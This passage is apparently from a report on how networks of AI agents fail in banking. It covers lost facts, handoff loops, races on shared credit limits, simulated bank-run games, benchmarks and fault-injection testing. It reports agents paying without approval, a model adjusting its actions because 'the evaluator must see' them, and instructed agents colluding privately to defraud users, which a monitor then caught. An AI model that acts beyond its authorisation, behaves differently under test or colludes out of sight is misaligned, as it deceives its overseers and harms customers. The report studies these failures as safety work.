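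A reader of the trace can spot the problem when the wording becomes more certain but the evidence stays the same. For example, "probably Australia" becomes "Australia", and then "country confirmed". The bank should look for this in successful cases too, because a guess may be right by chance. To support this kind of monitoring, *MASIF* (2026) studies errors that don't decide the outcome, in both successful and failed runs.

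The repair is to attach a source label to each important value:

| Part of the label | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Value | Australia |
| Origin | Lookup agent, from the town name alone |
| Status | Guess, 55% |
| Contrary evidence | A York in Britain also fits |
| Confirmed by | Nothing yet |

Later agents can copy a value's label but must not change it from "guess" to "confirmed" unless they attach a new document or search result. Ordinary software can enforce that rule, though it can't check whether the new document supports the claim. The software should also count the original sources for a value rather than the agents that repeat it.

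### A payment that goes round in a loop

Suppose the repair agent may fill in a payment's country only if it has a postcode. A payment arrives without one, so the agent returns it to the lookup agent. The lookup agent repeats its search, finds the same two towns and sends the payment forward again. The repair agent still has no postcode, so it returns the payment again.

Each of these steps makes sense on its own. The loop continues because neither agent can supply the missing fact and neither is responsible for ending the loop. If the agents don't keep a record of earlier rounds, they treat every return as the first.

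Cemri and colleagues found that the most common failure was repeating steps, and the third most common was missing the stopping point. Long tasks seem to make repetition worse. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a test in which web agents' success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when researchers placed the same tasks in a longer history. The agents often lost track of the goal and repeated unproductive steps, even though the information they needed was still available.

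Loops can also overload the rest of the network. If 100 payments on the hypothetical desk were stuck in loops and each was handed off every five seconds, they would produce 72,000 handoffs in an hour. The desk normally has 40,000 in a whole day.

A payment that returns to the same agent with the same question and no new evidence signals a loop. The bank can limit the number of handoffs. A normal payment on this desk needs four, and each return to the previous agent adds two, so a limit of eight allows two returns. A ninth handoff would send the payment to a person with a note of what is missing. Ordinary software must count the handoffs, because an agent that has lost its history would restart the count from zero.

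A stricter rule would allow a return only if it includes a new question or new information. That would stop the repair agent's second request immediately. Banning all returns would go too far, because some of them correct mistakes.

Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev, a network of AI agents, so that work went back for correction until the agent acting as chief technology officer accepted it or a maximum number of rounds was reached. With GPT-4o, success rose from eight of 32 programming tasks (25.0%) to 13 (40.6%). The set is small, and on an easier programming benchmark the gain was less than two percentage points. The result supports giving agents a few chances to correct their work, but it doesn't show how many a bank should allow.

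### A case that closes before anyone finishes it

In a money-laundering investigation, one agent writes a report, and another must file it with the authorities. The writing agent sets the status to "report complete" when it finishes the text. A third agent, which manages the list of open cases, takes "complete" to mean that the report has been filed and closes the case. The filing agent works only on open cases, so it never files the report.

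All three agents followed their instructions, but they used one word for two different events. Reid and colleagues describe a similar misunderstanding in a hypothetical power cut. An agent managing the electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent writing public announcements takes this to mean the repair is finished and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and causes a second blackout.

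The clearest sign of such an error is a closed case with no proof that the final action was taken. A filed report should have a receipt from the authority, and a sent payment should have a confirmation from the payment system. Software can check closed cases against these records every day.

To prevent the error, the bank can give each case one named owner, either a person or an agent such as the orchestrator. Other agents can finish their own parts, but only the owner may close the case. The software accepts the closure only if the receipt or confirmation is attached. When a case goes to another team, ownership has to pass explicitly, or the old and new owners may each leave the case to the other.

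Some experimental evidence supports restricting who can end the work. In ChatDev, an agent in a junior role sometimes ended a discussion before the group had dealt with every requirement. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the roles so that only a superior agent could finish a conversation. Success on the 32 tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, a gain of only three tasks that could be partly due to chance.

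### The wrong York on the payment desk

On the invented desk, several of these errors can combine in one payment. The invoice shows that the supplier is in York, England, but the payment message has no country code.

| Agent | What it does | What the file then contains |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reports the missing country but leaves out the postcode | Town: York |
| Address lookup | Chooses the York in Western Australia | Country: Australia |
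| Sanctions screening | Applies the rules for Australia | Australia screened, no match |
| Repair | Writes the Australian code into the payment | Country code: AU |
| Submission | Compares the code with the screened country | Both entries agree |

The third step has the most serious consequences. Suppose the bank's screening software uses the country to discard weak name matches. The supplier's name resembles that of a British company on a sanctions list, but the software discards the match because the file wrongly gives the supplier's country as Australia. The desk has a mandatory rule that sends every reported match to a person, but the rule doesn't apply here because the software reported no match.

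The final file looks better than it did at the start because it has a valid country code, a completed screening and two entries that agree. A reviewer or checking agent with only this file has little reason to object.

The error occurred because the intake agent lost a fact, the lookup agent treated a guess as an answer, and the final check compared two copies of the same mistake. Because a failed run can have several causes, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each one. If the bank recorded only "wrong country", it might retrain the lookup agent and leave the intake form unchanged.

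A compulsory postcode field would probably have prevented the mistake. A source label would have shown that the country came from the town name alone, which could have triggered an escalation. The desk could also compare the finished payment with the original documents. Here the invoice has a British postcode, and the supplier's account number begins with "GB", the code for a British account. A mismatch between the account's country and the country in the address is a reason to ask about the address, although it doesn't prove the address is wrong, because companies can hold accounts in several countries.

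At 99% accuracy, the lookup agent chooses the wrong country for 100 of the desk's 10,000 daily payments. If later agents copied the wrong country consistently, a program that checked only the file's internal consistency would catch none of these errors. Suppose the postcode or account number in the original documents contradicts the chosen country in 60 of the 100 payments. A program that compared the file with those documents would stop those 60 but miss the other 40, because nothing in the documents contradicts the chosen country. If reviewers corrected all 60, the bank would save $15,000 a day at $250 per error. If the program also stopped 2% of the 9,900 payments with the right country, reviewing those 198 payments would cost another $990 a day.

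## Conflicts between agents that each follow their own instructions

On the payment desk, the wrong York got through because one agent left out a fact that another needed. Agents working on separate cases can also produce a result the bank would never have approved, even when no fact is left out and each agent reads correct information, follows its instructions and stays within its authority. This can happen when they draw on the same money or pursue different goals with the same customer.

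### Three loans and one $50 million balance

Suppose a bank will lend no more than $200 million in total to a group of companies, and $50 million of that credit line is still available. The line is a shared limit, a cap on which several agents draw. Three lending agents, each serving a different company in the group, check the balance at 10:00, and all three see $50 million. Each spends two minutes assessing a request for $30 million, finds that it fits and commits the bank:

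$50 million − 3 × $30 million = −$40 million

The bank in this invented example is now $40 million over its limit. Any one of the loans would have kept it within the limit, but even two would have exceeded it by $10 million. An emergency stop would prevent further loans but would not cancel these three.

The ledger may not even show the problem. If each agent subtracts its loan from the balance it read and writes back the result, all three write $20 million. The last entry overwrites the others, an error database engineers call a lost update, so the ledger shows $20 million still available after $90 million of new loans.

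Language models make this old problem worse because they are slow. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a tool call takes milliseconds, while a model may reason for seconds or minutes. During that time, other agents can change the data it has read. They argue that many failures blamed on poor communication are timing conflicts. The share is uncertain because they count as evidence all the misalignment between agents in an earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' study. Some of that misalignment, such as withheld information, can happen without a timing conflict.

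Each agent's check was correct at the time, so more careful agents wouldn't have saved the credit line. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves more generally that agents that each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. If the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents can each validly spend 6, for a total of 12. Further checks between the agents don't help if none of them can see the total.

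Such conflicts are most likely when one event prompts many agents to act. In an example from *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), 50 purchasing agents can each order up to $50,000 of supplies, but the company tolerates only $250,000 of exposure in a day. On an ordinary day, their combined orders stay well below that limit. A warning of rising prices gives them all a reason to buy at once, and if each used its full allowance, they would spend $2.5 million. A bank's lending agents could react the same way to a rumour that credit will soon be scarce.

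### Reserving before acting

One repair is to make each agent reserve its amount in a shared ledger before it commits the bank. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the rule for accepting a new reservation:

amount already reserved + new amount ≤ limit

The ledger accepts the first request because $30 million is within the $50 million limit. It refuses the other two because either one would bring the total to $60 million. The refused agents can then offer a smaller loan from the remaining $20 million or hand the case to a person.

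The ledger has to check the request and record the reservation in one indivisible step. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes this from a preliminary check, which can reject a request that is too large but does not reserve anything for one that fits. All three lending agents would pass a preliminary check. People and older programs that lend to the same group must also use the ledger, or the total will be wrong.

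Reservations are quick to make, but they tie up capacity. If an agent reserves $30 million, sends the loan agreement and receives no reply, it can't release the money yet, because the company may have accepted. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) illustrates this problem with an invented airline that books hotel rooms. When the hotel's confirmation doesn't arrive, the airline keeps 72,000 UAE dirhams reserved until it knows whether the booking exists. If the bank takes two hours to find out whether the company accepted, its other agents can lend only $20 million during that time.

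An agent should therefore finish its assessment before it reserves anything. The assessment is wasted if the reservation is then rejected by the ledger, but the agent doesn't block $30 million while it works. It also needs to reserve the largest amount the loan could cost. For a loan in euros, that includes a margin for exchange-rate changes, and the ledger can release the unused part afterwards.

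### Waiting in a single queue

The bank could instead let only one agent at a time read the balance, assess its request and commit. The first agent lends $30 million, and the next reads a balance of $20 million. If each turn takes two minutes, the third agent waits four minutes. The queue can handle 30 requests an hour, so if 40 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 10 an hour.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested AI agents on a classic puzzle in which five diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each diner needs two forks to eat. If every diner picks up one fork and waits for another, nobody can eat, which is called deadlock. When all five agents acted at once, deadlock occurred in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random.

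Taking turns eliminated deadlock for both of these models. It didn't help Claude Opus 4.5, which still got stuck in 60% of runs, mostly because it kept choosing to wait. Taking turns also slowed the agents down. GPT-5.2's output fell from 0.446 to 0.115 meals per step. The paper is unclear about how many agents act in each step, so this drop isn't a reliable estimate of how much a queue slows agents down.

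The same deadlock can occur at a bank if a loan needs both room on the credit line and cash. One agent reserves the credit and waits for the cash, while another reserves the cash and waits for the credit. In the puzzle, a rule about which fork to pick up first cut Gemini's deadlocks from 90% to none in 20 runs. Three exchanges of messages before each move also eliminated deadlock, but a single exchange hardly helped. The bank doesn't have to rely on agents to follow an ordering rule, because its ledger can grant both reservations together or neither.

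### Splitting the limit

Separate sub-limits give each agent its own share of the overall limit, so it never has to consult the others. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) uses this method because agents can keep working when they lose contact with one another. The total stays within the overall limit as long as the shares don't add up to more than that limit.

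In the credit example, an equal split gives each agent $16.7 million, so none of them can make a $30 million loan, and the whole $50 million may go unused. An agent with no customers that day also can't pass its share to the others.

Mixing fixed allocations with a shared reserve loses less. The bank could give each of three agents $10 million and keep $20 million in a common reserve, which agents must book through the ledger. One agent could then lend $30 million, and the other two would still have $10 million each.

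| Repair | $30 million loans made | Cost in speed | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Three, $40 million over the limit | None | None |
| Reservation | One | One ledger entry per loan | Amounts reserved for loans that are still uncertain |
| Single queue | One | Up to four minutes' wait here | None held in advance |
| Equal sub-limits | None | None | Up to $50 million |
| Sub-limits with a reserve | One | A ledger entry for use of the reserve | Up to $10 million for each idle agent |

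Reservation is the best default for a credit line because it prevents the breach without making agents wait while others reason. A queue is simpler and good enough for a few requests an hour. Sub-limits suit agents with small, steady needs, or systems that must keep running when the ledger is unavailable.

### Why agents shouldn't just try again

Another possibility is to let agents act freely and correct any conflict afterwards. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods in *CoAgent*, using ten pairs of office and computer-maintenance tasks, with ten runs of each. They designed the pairs to make the two agents interfere with each other.

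Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. When an agent locked everything it had read until it finished, two agents working at the same time were 1.04 times as fast as two working one after the other. Cancelling and restarting an agent after a conflict was 0.93 times as fast as working in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens. These methods work well for database programs that finish in milliseconds, but with agents they waste minutes of reasoning.

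The researchers' own method alerts an agent when someone changes data it has relied on. The agent then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. This was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents work one at a time, but agents misjudged an alert in 5 of 100 runs. That error rate may be tolerable for a draft report, but not for a credit limit. The method also can't undo a payment, so an agent must wait for all agents ahead of it to finish before making one. The bank therefore still needs a check before any action involving money.

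### A collections agent and a hardship agent

Agents can also conflict when they aren't competing for limited money. In another invented case, a customer falls behind on a $6,000 loan after losing her job. At 11:00, the bank's hardship agent grants her three months without payments. At 14:00, the collections agent reaches her name on that morning's list of overdue accounts. It sends her a demand for the arrears and schedules a debit from her current account. Both agents have followed their instructions, but the customer has received two contradictory letters.

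The old list is one cause. Suppose the bank grants relief to 200 overdue customers a day and contacts 10% of overdue customers each day. It will then contact about 20 of those 200 on the day they get relief. If contact and relief happen at unrelated times, half of the 20 are contacted after the relief, so 10 customers a day receive a demand they shouldn't get.

A message from the hardship agent wouldn't reliably prevent this. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which one agent corrects a plan, but another starts on the original version before the correction arrives. The fact that the two agents write to different records doesn't help either. In one test by Lyu and colleagues, one agent listed a set of programs and repaired the faulty ones. After the first agent had made its list, but just before the repair, a second agent copied one of the faulty programs. The agents never changed the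 same item, yet the faulty copy survived and both reported success.

The other cause is conflicting goals, which would remain even if both agents had perfect information. If the collections agent's goal is to recover as much money as possible, it may treat the relief as one consideration among several. Reid and colleagues call this risk mixed motives. The bank has to decide which goal takes precedence, because neither agent can settle that from its own instructions.

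### Priority rules and a shared customer record

A priority rule determines which action the bank's systems allow when two agents want incompatible things. The rules could look like this:

| Conflict | Invented rule | Who may make an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Collections and hardship relief | Relief blocks demands, late fees and debits until its end date | Manager of the hardship team |
| Marketing and hardship relief | Relief blocks offers of new credit | Manager of the hardship team |
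| A payment and a fraud freeze | The freeze blocks every payment from the account | Fraud team |
| Two loans and too little credit | A loan the bank has already promised comes first | Credit officer |

The systems that send letters and debit accounts should enforce these rules. Each rule needs a precise scope, because relief on a loan may not cover the same customer's credit card, and a rule that blocks all letters would also stop legally required notices. The bank should also remove customers with relief from the collections agent's recovery target, so that getting around the block would not help the agent meet it.

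For the rules to work, all agents need to use one current customer record. It should contain the type of relief, the accounts it covers, its start and end dates, the person or agent that granted it, and a version number that goes up with every change. If the collections agent writes its letter from version 17 and the record has since reached version 18, the mailing system returns the letter to be checked again, so a letter is occasionally wasted.

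The version check prevents the conflict defined in *S-Bus* (2026), in which two agents read the same version and both act on it without rereading it. The bank should name the records that require this check instead of trying to detect everything an agent has relied on. In one *S-Bus* test, software could observe only 26% of what the agents read.

No bank can write a rule for every pair of agents. A bank with 140 agents, about the number of BNY's digital employees, would have 9,730 pairs. A bank can more easily list what its agents share, such as customers, accounts and limits, and name an owner for each rule that applies to more than one agent, as *Global Coherence* recommends. When two agents conflict and no rule applies, the action that is harder to reverse should wait until that owner decides.

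### Three financial games in FRAIL

Software can protect a credit limit, which is a fixed number, more easily than a bank's supply of cash when agents draw on it early because they expect others to do the same. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, studied this kind of behaviour with FRAIL, a set of simulated financial games in which nobody told the agents to destabilise anything. They tested seven models in September 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3.

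- **Bank run:** 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money. The bank has little cash and must sell long-term assets at a loss to pay them.
- **Debt rollover:** eight lenders have loans to one borrower that fall due in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each lender can extend its loan or demand repayment, but the borrower's assets start to pay out only in round 4.
- **Crowdfunding:** 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14. They have nine rounds, and money they haven't pledged earns interest.

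In the bank run, everyone gets their deposit back with 11.4% interest if enough depositors stay. Once the bank runs out of cash, it has to sell 1.18 units of assets to pay out one unit. Those assets would later have paid 1.33, while the withdrawal cancels a future debt of only 1.11. Each such withdrawal costs the bank about 0.22 units. The bank becomes insolvent once depositors have withdrawn more than 8.48 of the 15 units, so a depositor who fears that others will leave has a good reason to withdraw first.

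The researchers ran each game 35 times, five with each of seven models. When the agents could not communicate or make agreements, 77% of the bank-run games and 83% of the debt-rollover games failed, compared with 23% of the crowdfunding games. Four of the models failed every bank-run game. In debt rollover, 26 of the 29 failures happened before the borrower's first assets paid out. Coordination was easier in crowdfunding because a backer who waits doesn't damage the project for the others.

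The design may exaggerate the failures because each depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the software then drew the action at random. A depositor who gives 7% in every round seems to want to stay, but over 12 rounds such depositors would withdraw 58% of the money, enough to make the bank fail. Such small probabilities can't fully explain the failures, however, because the average probability rose towards 53%.

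### Three ways to commit

The researchers then let the agents make commitments, which the software enforced:

- **Compensated commitments:** the bank, borrower or project founder offers money to agents who promise not to leave. Those who accept can't change their minds, and they are paid only if the venture succeeds.
- **Centralized agreements:** the same central player asks for commitments without paying. Those who sign can leave after one round's notice.
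- **Participant-led coalitions:** depositors, lenders or backers organise a group themselves. Members can see how much the group has committed and can vote to tell outsiders. They can leave after giving notice but can't rejoin.

All three reduced failures in every game. The results for individual models add up to the following totals:

| Failures in 35 runs | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
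|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 27 (77%) | 29 (83%) | 8 (23%) |
| Compensated commitments | 16 (46%) | 17 (49%) | 1 (3%) |
| Centralized agreements | 10 (29%) | 13 (37%) | 5 (14%) |
| Participant-led coalitions | 9 (26%) | 15 (43%) | 5 (14%) |

Coalitions did best in the bank run, although they beat centralized agreements by only one game. All nine coalition failures came from the two GPT models among the seven tested. Centralized agreements did best in debt rollover, scoring 0.627 to the coalitions' 0.555 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible total payoff) to 1 (the best), but the difference was well within the margin of error. The ranking also varied by model. DeepSeek failed every debt rollover under a centralized agreement but succeeded in four of five with a coalition.

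Fu and colleagues repeated the games with four of the models under easier and harder financial conditions, and the best approach again depended on the game. Each time, coalitions scored highest in the bank run and centralized agreements scored highest in debt rollover. Under the harder conditions, centralized agreements scored 0.770 in debt rollover, compared with 0.250 for coalitions.

Payment was less effective than might be expected because the promised money counted as a debt of the bank, so the bank could afford fewer commitments. Depositors committed an average of 8.9 units in exchange for payment and 11.9 units in coalitions. In crowdfunding, though, payment led to the fewest failures, while coalitions produced the highest total payoff because their projects started sooner.

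Part of the improvement comes directly from locking in funds. The bank fails only if more than 8.48 of its 15 units are withdrawn, so locking in 6.52 units is enough to keep it safe. Coalition members committed an average of 6.35 units in the first round. The commitments also seem to have influenced depositors who hadn't joined, since their average probability of withdrawing stayed near 20% instead of rising towards 53%. Across all three games, 82% of runs succeeded when agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. This is a correlation, and the low-commitment group includes the runs in which agents couldn't commit at all.

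### What FRAIL can tell a single bank

Five runs per model are too few for firm conclusions about any one model. If a model fails all five, its true success rate could still be as high as 43%. The researchers set the parameters so that cooperation would succeed but failure was possible, so 77% is not an estimate of how often real banks would fail. Agents that could commit also received more information, so the tests don't separate the effect of commitment from the effect of knowing what others had done. The bank-run instructions also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals may indicate higher risk.

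One model played every role in each game. Agents from different suppliers might behave differently, but a bank that runs all its agents on a single model resembles the test more than it resembles a real market.

The largest difference is that FRAIL's agents act for separate parties, each with its own money, while desks inside one bank share an owner. The desks' agents could still behave like the depositors if each has its own targets and draws cash early in case other desks use it up, but this is an inference that FRAIL didn't test. Unlike independent depositors, the desks also have a central treasury, which can assign them cash at the start of the day and require them to return what they don't need, without waiting for the agents to form a coalition. The timing in FRAIL suggests doing this before cash becomes scarce.

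### Withdrawal cascades and collusion

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, used language models to stand in for human depositors. Their simulation was based on the crisis of March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed, and had three banks with 50 depositors each. Depositors could withdraw or stay, and post messages that others read in the next round. When panic could spread only through customers with accounts at two banks, it reached First Republic in 20% of simulations. When it could also spread through social networks and news of the first bank's trouble, First Republic failed in 85%.

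The researchers report a tipping point at about 0.10 in the "spillover rate", which measures how strongly news about one bank affects depositors at another. The tipping point looks less sharp in their figures, where First Republic failed in 65% of runs even at a rate of zero, with the other channels at normal strength. The main results with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, also come from a single run. The study is more useful to a bank as a warning about how customers may react together than as evidence about the bank's own agents.

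In FRAIL, communication helped agents avoid a collective failure, but it can also help them do harm. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) told 10 agents on a simulated social platform to defraud as many as possible of 100 other agents playing ordinary users. When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1 and could plan together in private, they defrauded 41% of the users, compared with 17% when they couldn't.

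The researchers gave the agents their fraudulent goal, so the study doesn't show that a bank's agents would start to collude by themselves. It does give a reason to restrict private channels between agents that are supposed to check each other. In a test with a different model, DeepSeek-V3, a monitoring agent that removed suspicious accounts cut the share of defrauded users from 15% to 3%. It caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters without removing any ordinary users, although it saw only public posts and comments.

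## Testing, monitoring and stopping the network

Three lending agents can each pass every test and still together exceed a credit limit, so a bank has to test the network as well as each agent. It shouldn't start with the whole network, because it would then be hard to tell whether a wrong payment came from an agent, a handoff or the payment system.

### From one agent to live payments

The bank can find causes more easily if each test adds one new source of trouble. For the invented payment-repair desk, the order could be:

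1. Each agent: the lookup agent finds the country for past payments to which the bank knows the right answer. Engineers also confirm that it can't write to the payment record.
2. Each handoff: software checks that the postcode and other compulsory facts reach the next agent.
3. The whole network: all five agents repair payments in a copy of the payment system, many at once.
4. Injected faults: engineers delete a field, delay a message or switch off the mapping service on purpose.
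5. Operation alongside staff: the agents process copies of the day's payments while clerks do the real work, and the agents' results have no effect.
6. Limited release: the agents repair a small share of low-value payments, and a person approves every one.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends testing agents individually and together, in an environment close to the real one, and repeating the tests because the same input can lead to different results. In one of its case studies, a consultancy tested permissions by logging in to a property company's agent system under seven accounts with different rights. It asked indirect questions about four areas of the business to see whether the agents would reveal figures that a user wasn't allowed to see.

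In the fifth stage, the clerks shouldn't see the agents' answers. When the clerks and agents disagree, a third person has to decide who was right. The agents work on copies at this stage, so they don't use up a credit line or fill the reviewers' queue. Those effects first appear in the limited release.

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, released AI coding assistants in phases, according to IMDA. GovTech began in October 2025 with its own staff, low-risk systems and no outside tools connected through MCP. It then prepared to extend the assistants to developers in other agencies, and later to contractors. A bank could also release agents in phases, expanding by payment amount, currency or type.

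### What Bank-World found

A public benchmark can help with the first stage. The one closest to a bank's daily work, *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), appeared in October 2026 and tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In half of the tasks, the agent receives one assignment and works alone. In the other half, it works with a simulated manager who supplies information, approves requests and changes instructions. Each model attempted every task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts.

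An attempt counts as a full pass only if it meets every scored requirement that applies. An agent that calculates a loan repayment correctly but pays it before the approval arrives therefore does not get a full pass.

| Model | Full passes, working alone | Tasks passed all eight times | Full passes, with a manager | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 of 25 | 42.5% | 5 of 25 |
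| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 of 25 | 44.0% | 2 of 25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 of 25 | 36.5% | 1 of 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 of 25 | 36.5% | 0 of 25 |

The ranking is uncertain because each half has only 25 tasks. The 95% interval for Sol's 55.0% runs from 39.5% to 70.0%, and the differences on tasks with a manager are inconclusive.

On the tasks without a manager, the agents got the main decision wrong in 226 of 800 attempts. In another 173, they decided correctly but didn't complete the required actions. Other failures came up repeatedly in particular tasks:

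- Charging twice: when refunding a merchant, agents deducted the fees from the refund and then charged them again in 27 of 32 attempts. In 23 of these, the customer received $344.20 too little.
- Wrong shares: in 15 of 32 attempts, agents paid out exactly the right total of $40,000 to three business partners but gave each the wrong amount.
- Missing approval: in nine tasks that Rupawalla audited, agents acted without a matching approval in 41 of 255 attempts (16%). Some paid while the request was still pending. Grok made no such mistake.

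A bank's own tests should therefore compare the amount paid to each recipient, since the total can balance even when individual amounts are wrong. The bank should also check that its tests detect faults. Rupawalla introduced 141 faults, such as a one-cent error or a late approval, into runs on the tasks with a manager. In 120 cases, the fault caused an additional check to fail. The remaining 21 included duplicate payments that the simulated bank automatically rejected, and actions that only the model grading the attempts could assess.

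Bank-World has one author, who works for the company Arcanum Labs and keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily repeat the results. Grok played the manager. Sol graded the attempts, and a second grader, Opus, agreed with it on about 97% of the criteria, but both graders were also among the models tested. Each attempt used a single agent, so Bank-World doesn't by itself show whether a network would do better or worse.

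Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a development run, Gemini split a $204 credit into two payments, reasoning that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". The split did no harm, but it is a reason to keep the stage that uses copies of real payments.

### Eight runs and 3,000 cases

One successful run says little about the next. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row is

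0.9^8 = 0.43, or 43%

The formula also assumes that every run has the same chance of success. Working without a manager in Bank-World, Sol passed 55% of its attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all eight attempts on 0.8% of them (0.55^8). It did so on 32%, because it always passed some tasks and never passed others. The bank should report test results separately for each type of payment, since an average can hide a type that nearly always fails.

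Rare errors require large tests. Suppose the bank wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of payments are wrong. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of n payments would contain no error with probability 0.999^n. This probability has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

The desk receives 3,000 payments in less than a third of a day, but somebody has to establish the right answer for each, which takes 150 hours at three minutes a payment. If one error occurs during the test, the number of payments required rises to about 4,700.

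A good network can also fail this test by chance. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 payments without an error. A test of 10,000 payments could allow four errors and still support the same claim, and the network's chance of passing would rise to 44%. The bank has to set the number of payments and the number of errors allowed before it starts, or it will be tempted to keep testing until the result looks good.

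The desk's agents fall far short of this standard. Even among the 8,000 payments they handle alone, 0.5% are wrong, which would mean about 15 errors in a test of 3,000. The test payments also have to be varied. If all 3,000 come from one customer who always writes addresses the same way, they may test the same thing 3,000 times.

### Breaking the network on purpose

Introducing faults deliberately shows whether a network detects them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix, which caused failures in its live systems. A bank should do this in a copy of its network, where the faults can't affect customers' payments.

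In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intercepted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. The 100 tasks involved websites, software and office work, but not finance. The researchers dropped or delayed messages, removed parts of them or changed their content. Of the 15,882 runs in which the main faults reached their target, 80.2% failed.

Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the network carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. The share depended on the fault:

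| Injected fault | Silent failures |
|---|---|
| Part of a message is missing | 76.2% |
| The content is wrong but readable | 26.3% |
| A request for work never arrives | 2.3% |
| The evidence never arrives, or arrives too late | 0% |

A lost message usually stops the work, but an incomplete one looks normal to the agent that receives it. When engineers test the payment desk, they should therefore try removing just the postcode from a handoff as well as blocking the whole handoff. One case in the study was a silent failure even though the answer was right, because the evidence that the test required was missing.

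When the agents worked in a line, 3.3% of the faulted runs succeeded. When the agent that gathered the evidence also had a direct path to the agent that made the decision, 53.0% did. The comparison favours the second arrangement because the researchers built the direct path so that the injected fault couldn't affect it. The result still supports giving the desk's submission agent the original invoice. Replacing the model rescued at most 4.5% of the failed runs.

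Engineers can misread the results of such tests. If they plant a false country in a message and the repair agent uses it, they may conclude that the agent ignored contrary evidence in the invoice. *SSCBench* (2026), which examined 1,191 faulted runs, notes that this conclusion holds only if the agent saw the contrary evidence before it first used the false fact. To check this, the engineers need a record of what each agent had read at each step. A tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) stores matching traces of normal and faulted runs, but people still have to compare them.

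### How trading tests exaggerate returns

Trading agents have their own literature of impressive results, mostly from backtests, which apply a strategy to past prices. Nguyen and Pham identify five flaws in these tests. Each has a likely equivalent in payment repair:

| Flaw | In a trading test | On the invented desk |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead bias | The model's training data already covered the later prices | The test record already contains the clerk's correction |
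| Survivorship bias | The test leaves out companies that have since failed | The test leaves out payments that the bank never managed to repair |
| Overfitting | Developers adjust the system until it does well on one past period | Engineers rewrite instructions until the same test payments come out right |
| Missing costs | Returns ignore the cost of trading | Savings ignore the reviewers' time |
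| A single market phase | Prices rose throughout the test | The test covers only a quiet month |

These flaws can turn a loss into a reported profit. FinMem, a single-agent trading system, had a published return of 23% on Microsoft shares. When other researchers included trading costs and used a slightly different period, the return fell to −22%. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

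Trading costs alone can determine whether a network makes money. If buying and selling a share costs 0.1% to 0.2% of its value, a system that does so on each of about 250 trading days a year loses 25 to 50 percentage points of annual return. HedgeAgents, a network of trading agents, has a reported three-year return of 405% before such costs. Another network, TradingAgents, was tested over three months in which the shares it traded were rising.

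None of the eight systems with published trading results met more than two of the five standards that Nguyen and Pham propose. They suspect that the way agents coordinate affects trading decisions more than the choice of model does, but acknowledge that nobody can test this hypothesis properly until the evaluations improve. A bank shouldn't treat the published returns as evidence for or against it.

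### BNY's sixteen steps

According to Microsoft, an idea at BNY goes through sixteen steps before it becomes a working agent, including review boards, compliance checks and evaluations of model risk.

OpenAI describes three of the bodies involved. A data use review board brings together specialists in areas such as privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property. A release board reviews each project again before it goes into production. The Enterprise AI Council oversees policy across the bank and evaluates uses that are new or could have a large impact.

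The bank also limits how widely employees can share the agents they build. At first, employees could build agents only for themselves, but certain teams can now share theirs with up to ten colleagues. The bank is developing a process that covers the introduction, scorecards and eventual retirement of digital employees.

Axios' *AI in the C-suite* (2026) notes that OpenAI also has BNY's chief executive on its board. Both suppliers describe who reviews an agent, but not how accurate it has to be, how many cases it has to pass or how often the review boards reject one. Sixteen steps with no pass mark could let a weak agent through, so the number of steps is not evidence of safety.

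Approval also has to continue after launch. BNY promises continuous monitoring and change management in *Our Commitment to the Responsible, Ethical Use of Data and AI*. IMDA suggests a light review for small changes to an agent's instructions and a full review for a new model. But it warns that small changes can have large effects in a complex system, so the bank should rerun a fixed set of test payments after every change.

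### Five measures of trouble

Once the desk is live, staff can't know straight away which payments are wrong. They can watch measures that tend to change when something has gone wrong:

| Measure | Normal on the invented desk | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | 20% of payments | Below 18% or above 22% |
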